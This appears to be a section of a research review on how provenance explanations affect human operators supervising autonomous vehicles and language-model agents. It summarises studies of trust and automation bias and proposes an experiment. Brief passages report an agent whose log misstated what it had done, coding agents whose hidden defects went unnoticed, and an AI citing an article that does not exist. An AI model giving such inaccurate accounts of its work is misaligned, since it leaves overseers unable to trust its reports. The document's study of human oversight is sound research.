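Chiyah Garcia and colleagues call these ratings mental model scores, but the ratings measure how much participants felt they had learned. The researchers did not test whether participants could predict what a vehicle would do next. Participants had also rated their prior understanding above 6 out of 7, so they may not have needed the detail. In an earlier study of song recommendations, which needed no specialist knowledge, giving several detailed reasons worked best.

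The missions also showed why timing matters. MIRIAM calculated the likely reasons from whatever data had arrived over slow, unreliable underwater communication links. In one mission, the most likely reason changed between the operator's first and second questions. People who had seen only one reason then watched the system replace it with another, which Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest may have lowered their trust. If an operator asks early, it seems better to give all the reasons that are still possible and confirm one later.

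MIRIAM's reasons came from an expert who had talked through videos of missions, not from a record of each decision. A provenance generator with a complete log has less need to offer alternative reasons, but it would need them when a vehicle's messages arrive late and the link between an alert and its source is still missing.

### Information on demand

A designer can let the operator ask for more explanation instead of fixing the amount in advance. Vered, Howe and colleagues tested this with 36 students, in work presented at the *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* workshop. The students monitored sites with several unmanned vehicles while an agent proposed two plans, and they chose the better one or rejected both. In one version they chose which parts of the agent's reasoning to open, and in the other they went through all of it in a fixed order.

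| Measure | On demand | Fixed order | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 55.0% | 50.6% | 0.31 |
| Response time (lower is faster) | 55.5 | 65.0 | 0.04 |
| Trust | 4.04 | 3.66 | 0.01 |
| Usability | 2.23 | 2.13 | 0.25 |

Only the differences in response time and trust were statistically significant. Vered and colleagues also report lower workload, but they inferred it from response time, because the published results contain no workload scale. People who skip information finish sooner even if the work feels no easier. The journal version, *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020), also reports higher trust, with performance the same or sometimes better.

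Later experiments are less encouraging. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, asked 73 students, and then another 88, to choose the better of two vehicles for a series of missions. A program called the Recommender advised them and was right 80% of the time. When the students could choose whether to see how it had calculated its advice, they did so on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, although they would not have had to wait for it. Twelve of the first group and 21 of the second never asked to see it.

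Letting people choose whether to see the details did not make their decisions more accurate than always or never showing them. In the first experiment, students asked for details more often on missions they thought were difficult, but not significantly more often on missions where a mistake would cost them more of their bonus (40% against 37%).

Explanations on demand require the operator to know when to ask, but a relay that relies on a ten-minute-old track report looks no harder to judge than any other. The announcement should therefore include the report's age whenever it exceeds some limit. Details that matter only to a curious operator, such as which component passed on the request, can more safely wait until the operator asks.

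### When explanations make people agree with bad advice

In 2024, Tatasciore and colleagues used much the same task to compare a basic display with a detailed one. Each of 131 students completed 100 missions with each display and had 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was right 75% of the time.

| Measure | Basic display | Detailed display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% |
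| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The detailed display improved everything except students' rejection of wrong advice, even though it contained the evidence they needed to reject that advice. For example, if the Recommender had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its bar chart, and a student could spot the omission by comparing the chart with the map.

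Signal detection theory helps to explain this result. It separates how well people distinguish right advice from wrong (d′) from how inclined they are to agree (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice that people accept, and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, and a more negative c means they have a stronger tendency to agree.

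With the detailed display, students were better at telling good advice from wrong advice (d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15), but they also agreed more readily (c moved from −0.25 to −0.39). For wrong advice, the two changes cancelled out, so students rejected about as much of it as before. Over 100 missions, the detailed display produced about four more correct decisions, almost all from accepting good advice, so it would not protect an operator from a mistaken relay.

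Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six experiments with this task and again found higher trust, lower workload and better acceptance of correct advice, with no reliable change in the rejection of wrong advice. In an earlier experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, which the 2024 paper cites, more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice and at telling it from correct advice.

In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) tested explanations in a game and a simulated radiology task. Automation bias is the habit of relying on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. The explanations didn't reduce it and sometimes increased it, although people finished sooner.

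### Changing the design to reduce over-reliance

One response is to tell people how confident the system is. About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew these meant 90% and 60%. They rejected 74% of the wrong advice given with lower confidence and 64% of that given with higher confidence. But they also rejected more correct advice when confidence was lower, and overall did no better than students who saw no confidence information.

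DIVE's confidence ratings could have the same effect on an operator. A low rating for the track report might make the operator more suspicious of the relay without helping them decide whether to cancel it. Adding the reason for the rating, such as "this position is ten minutes old", would at least give them something to check.

The system's reliability also affects whether people use the details. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff and colleagues varied both reliability and transparency. According to Tatasciore and colleagues' summary, more transparency helped people reject wrong advice when the Recommender was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. Rare errors are therefore the hardest for explanations to help people catch, and a good command system's errors would mostly be rare.

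Another response treats over-reliance as the result of people weighing the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In five maze experiments with 731 people, over-reliance on an AI helper depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was and how much money was at stake. Explanations may reduce over-reliance if checking them takes much less effort than solving the problem unaided. For the relay, the sentence "The drone was about to go out of range" is easy to read but takes some work to check. If the display put the reported position beside the latest one, the operator could quickly see that the drone had turned back.

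### Supervising language-model agents

People who supervise language-model agents have similar difficulties. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of a web-browsing agent that shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants used the agent for three tasks at once and could correct it at any time. Among finished attempts, they and the agent got one of nine pizza orders wrong, along with five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket prices. One participant read the agent's log correctly and believed that the agent had put three items in the shopping cart, but the log was wrong and the cart contained only two.

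In the second study, participants used three kinds of summary to judge finished tasks. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a "reasonable" process.

This finding matters for provenance explanations because they usually describe a process. An explanation such as "The policy checker raised an alert, the plan monitor requested a relay and the task manager re-tasked a vehicle" sounds reasonable whether or not the drone needed a relay. An explanation that focused on requirements and assumptions would be easier to challenge: "A relay is needed only if the drone is still heading out of range. Its last reported position is ten minutes old."

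Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, these estimates are rough, but they fit the results from the vehicle experiments, where more information also made people quicker and more trusting without making them better at rejecting bad advice.

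People can also be confident in a coding agent's work when they have missed its defects. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that wrote correct code, code that visibly failed the available checks, or code that passed them despite a hidden defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects because they ran only general checks or misread evidence of the defect, yet they remained highly confident.

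Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 other people and heard that repeated success led users to stop checking. One became careful again only after an AI system cited an article that did not exist. An operator who has seen agents relay information correctly thirty times may likewise not check the thirty-first explanation. An explanation generator can show a warning when the record contains a known sign of trouble, such as an old report, but not when a fault left no trace in the record.

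*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced developers took the shortcut of treating an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. An explanation should therefore put any departure from the plan near the start.

Long traces are a poor remedy. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) cites evidence that wordy reasoning traces can make users perform worse and judge their own performance poorly. It also points out that most oversight tools assume users have time to inspect carefully, while people waiting for an agent often have only a short gap of unpredictable length. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later, and one said it was hard to go back after missing a point. So the system should have a summary ready when the person returns, starting with the events that need a decision.

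### A test of provenance explanations

None of these experiments used explanations generated from a provenance graph. A direct test would show operators the same incidents with and without such an explanation, including some incidents in which the system was wrong.

Each operator could judge 36 recorded incidents, 12 in each of three conditions:

- the ordinary map and status display
- the same display with a plain list of the logged events
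- the same display with a provenance explanation of about the same length as the list

The list shows whether selecting and structuring the events adds anything to having them. Every incident should appear in all three conditions, but for different operators, so that nobody judges the same incident twice and no condition gets the easier incidents.

In each condition, three of the 12 incidents would contain a mistaken action. That makes the system 75% reliable, above the 70% threshold that Tatasciore and colleagues cite for people to rely on automation. Of the nine mistaken actions across the conditions, six could have a flaw that appears in the record, such as an outdated track report. The other three could have a flaw visible only on the map, such as a false position that the recorder logged as genuine. A good explanation should help operators catch the first six without making them more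 likely to accept the other three.

Operators would supervise other vehicles throughout and decide whether to keep or cancel each action. The researchers would record:

| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Mental model | Predictions of what the system would do after a stated change, scored against a rerun of the software |
| Error detection | Share of mistaken actions that operators cancel, and whether they name the flaw |
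| Workload | Missed events involving other vehicles, and a rating after each incident |
| Trust | Difference between how often operators keep sound actions and how often they keep mistaken ones, with their confidence in each decision |

They should also record what operators do after finding a flaw. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention a comparison of ways to supervise computer-using agents, in which the method affected how often people saw problem actions more than it affected their ability to correct them. An operator who cancels the relay but sends the wrong vehicle to replace it has detected the error without fixing it.

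The researchers should define success before the test. A sensible rule is that operators who see the explanation should cancel more mistaken actions without canceling more sound ones. If they let more of both kinds proceed, the explanation has only made them more willing to accept whatever the agent does.

The number of operators depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose operators cancel 60% of mistaken actions with the ordinary display, and an increase to 75% would be worth having. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a simple formula gives the number of judgements needed in each condition:

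n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25] / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

With three mistaken actions per condition, that requires about 50 operators. The formula treats every judgement as independent, so the researchers would need a pilot study to measure how much one operator's answers resemble each other. They would also need more operators to analyse the two kinds of flaw separately.

Fifty trained operators would be hard to find, since Allied IMPACT's trial had only seven experts. Researchers could begin with students, as Tatasciore and colleagues did, but experts may use different strategies. An expert who knows how fast a drone can turn back, for instance, might question an old position report that a student would accept. A smaller study with experts could then test whether they benefit from the same explanations.

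A second experiment could vary the timing, giving some operators the explanation as soon as the system acts and others when they next look at the vehicle. An immediate explanation leaves more time to reverse a mistake, but it may interrupt something more urgent. The researchers would therefore have to count both the relays that immediate explanations help operators cancel and the errors they cause in other tasks.
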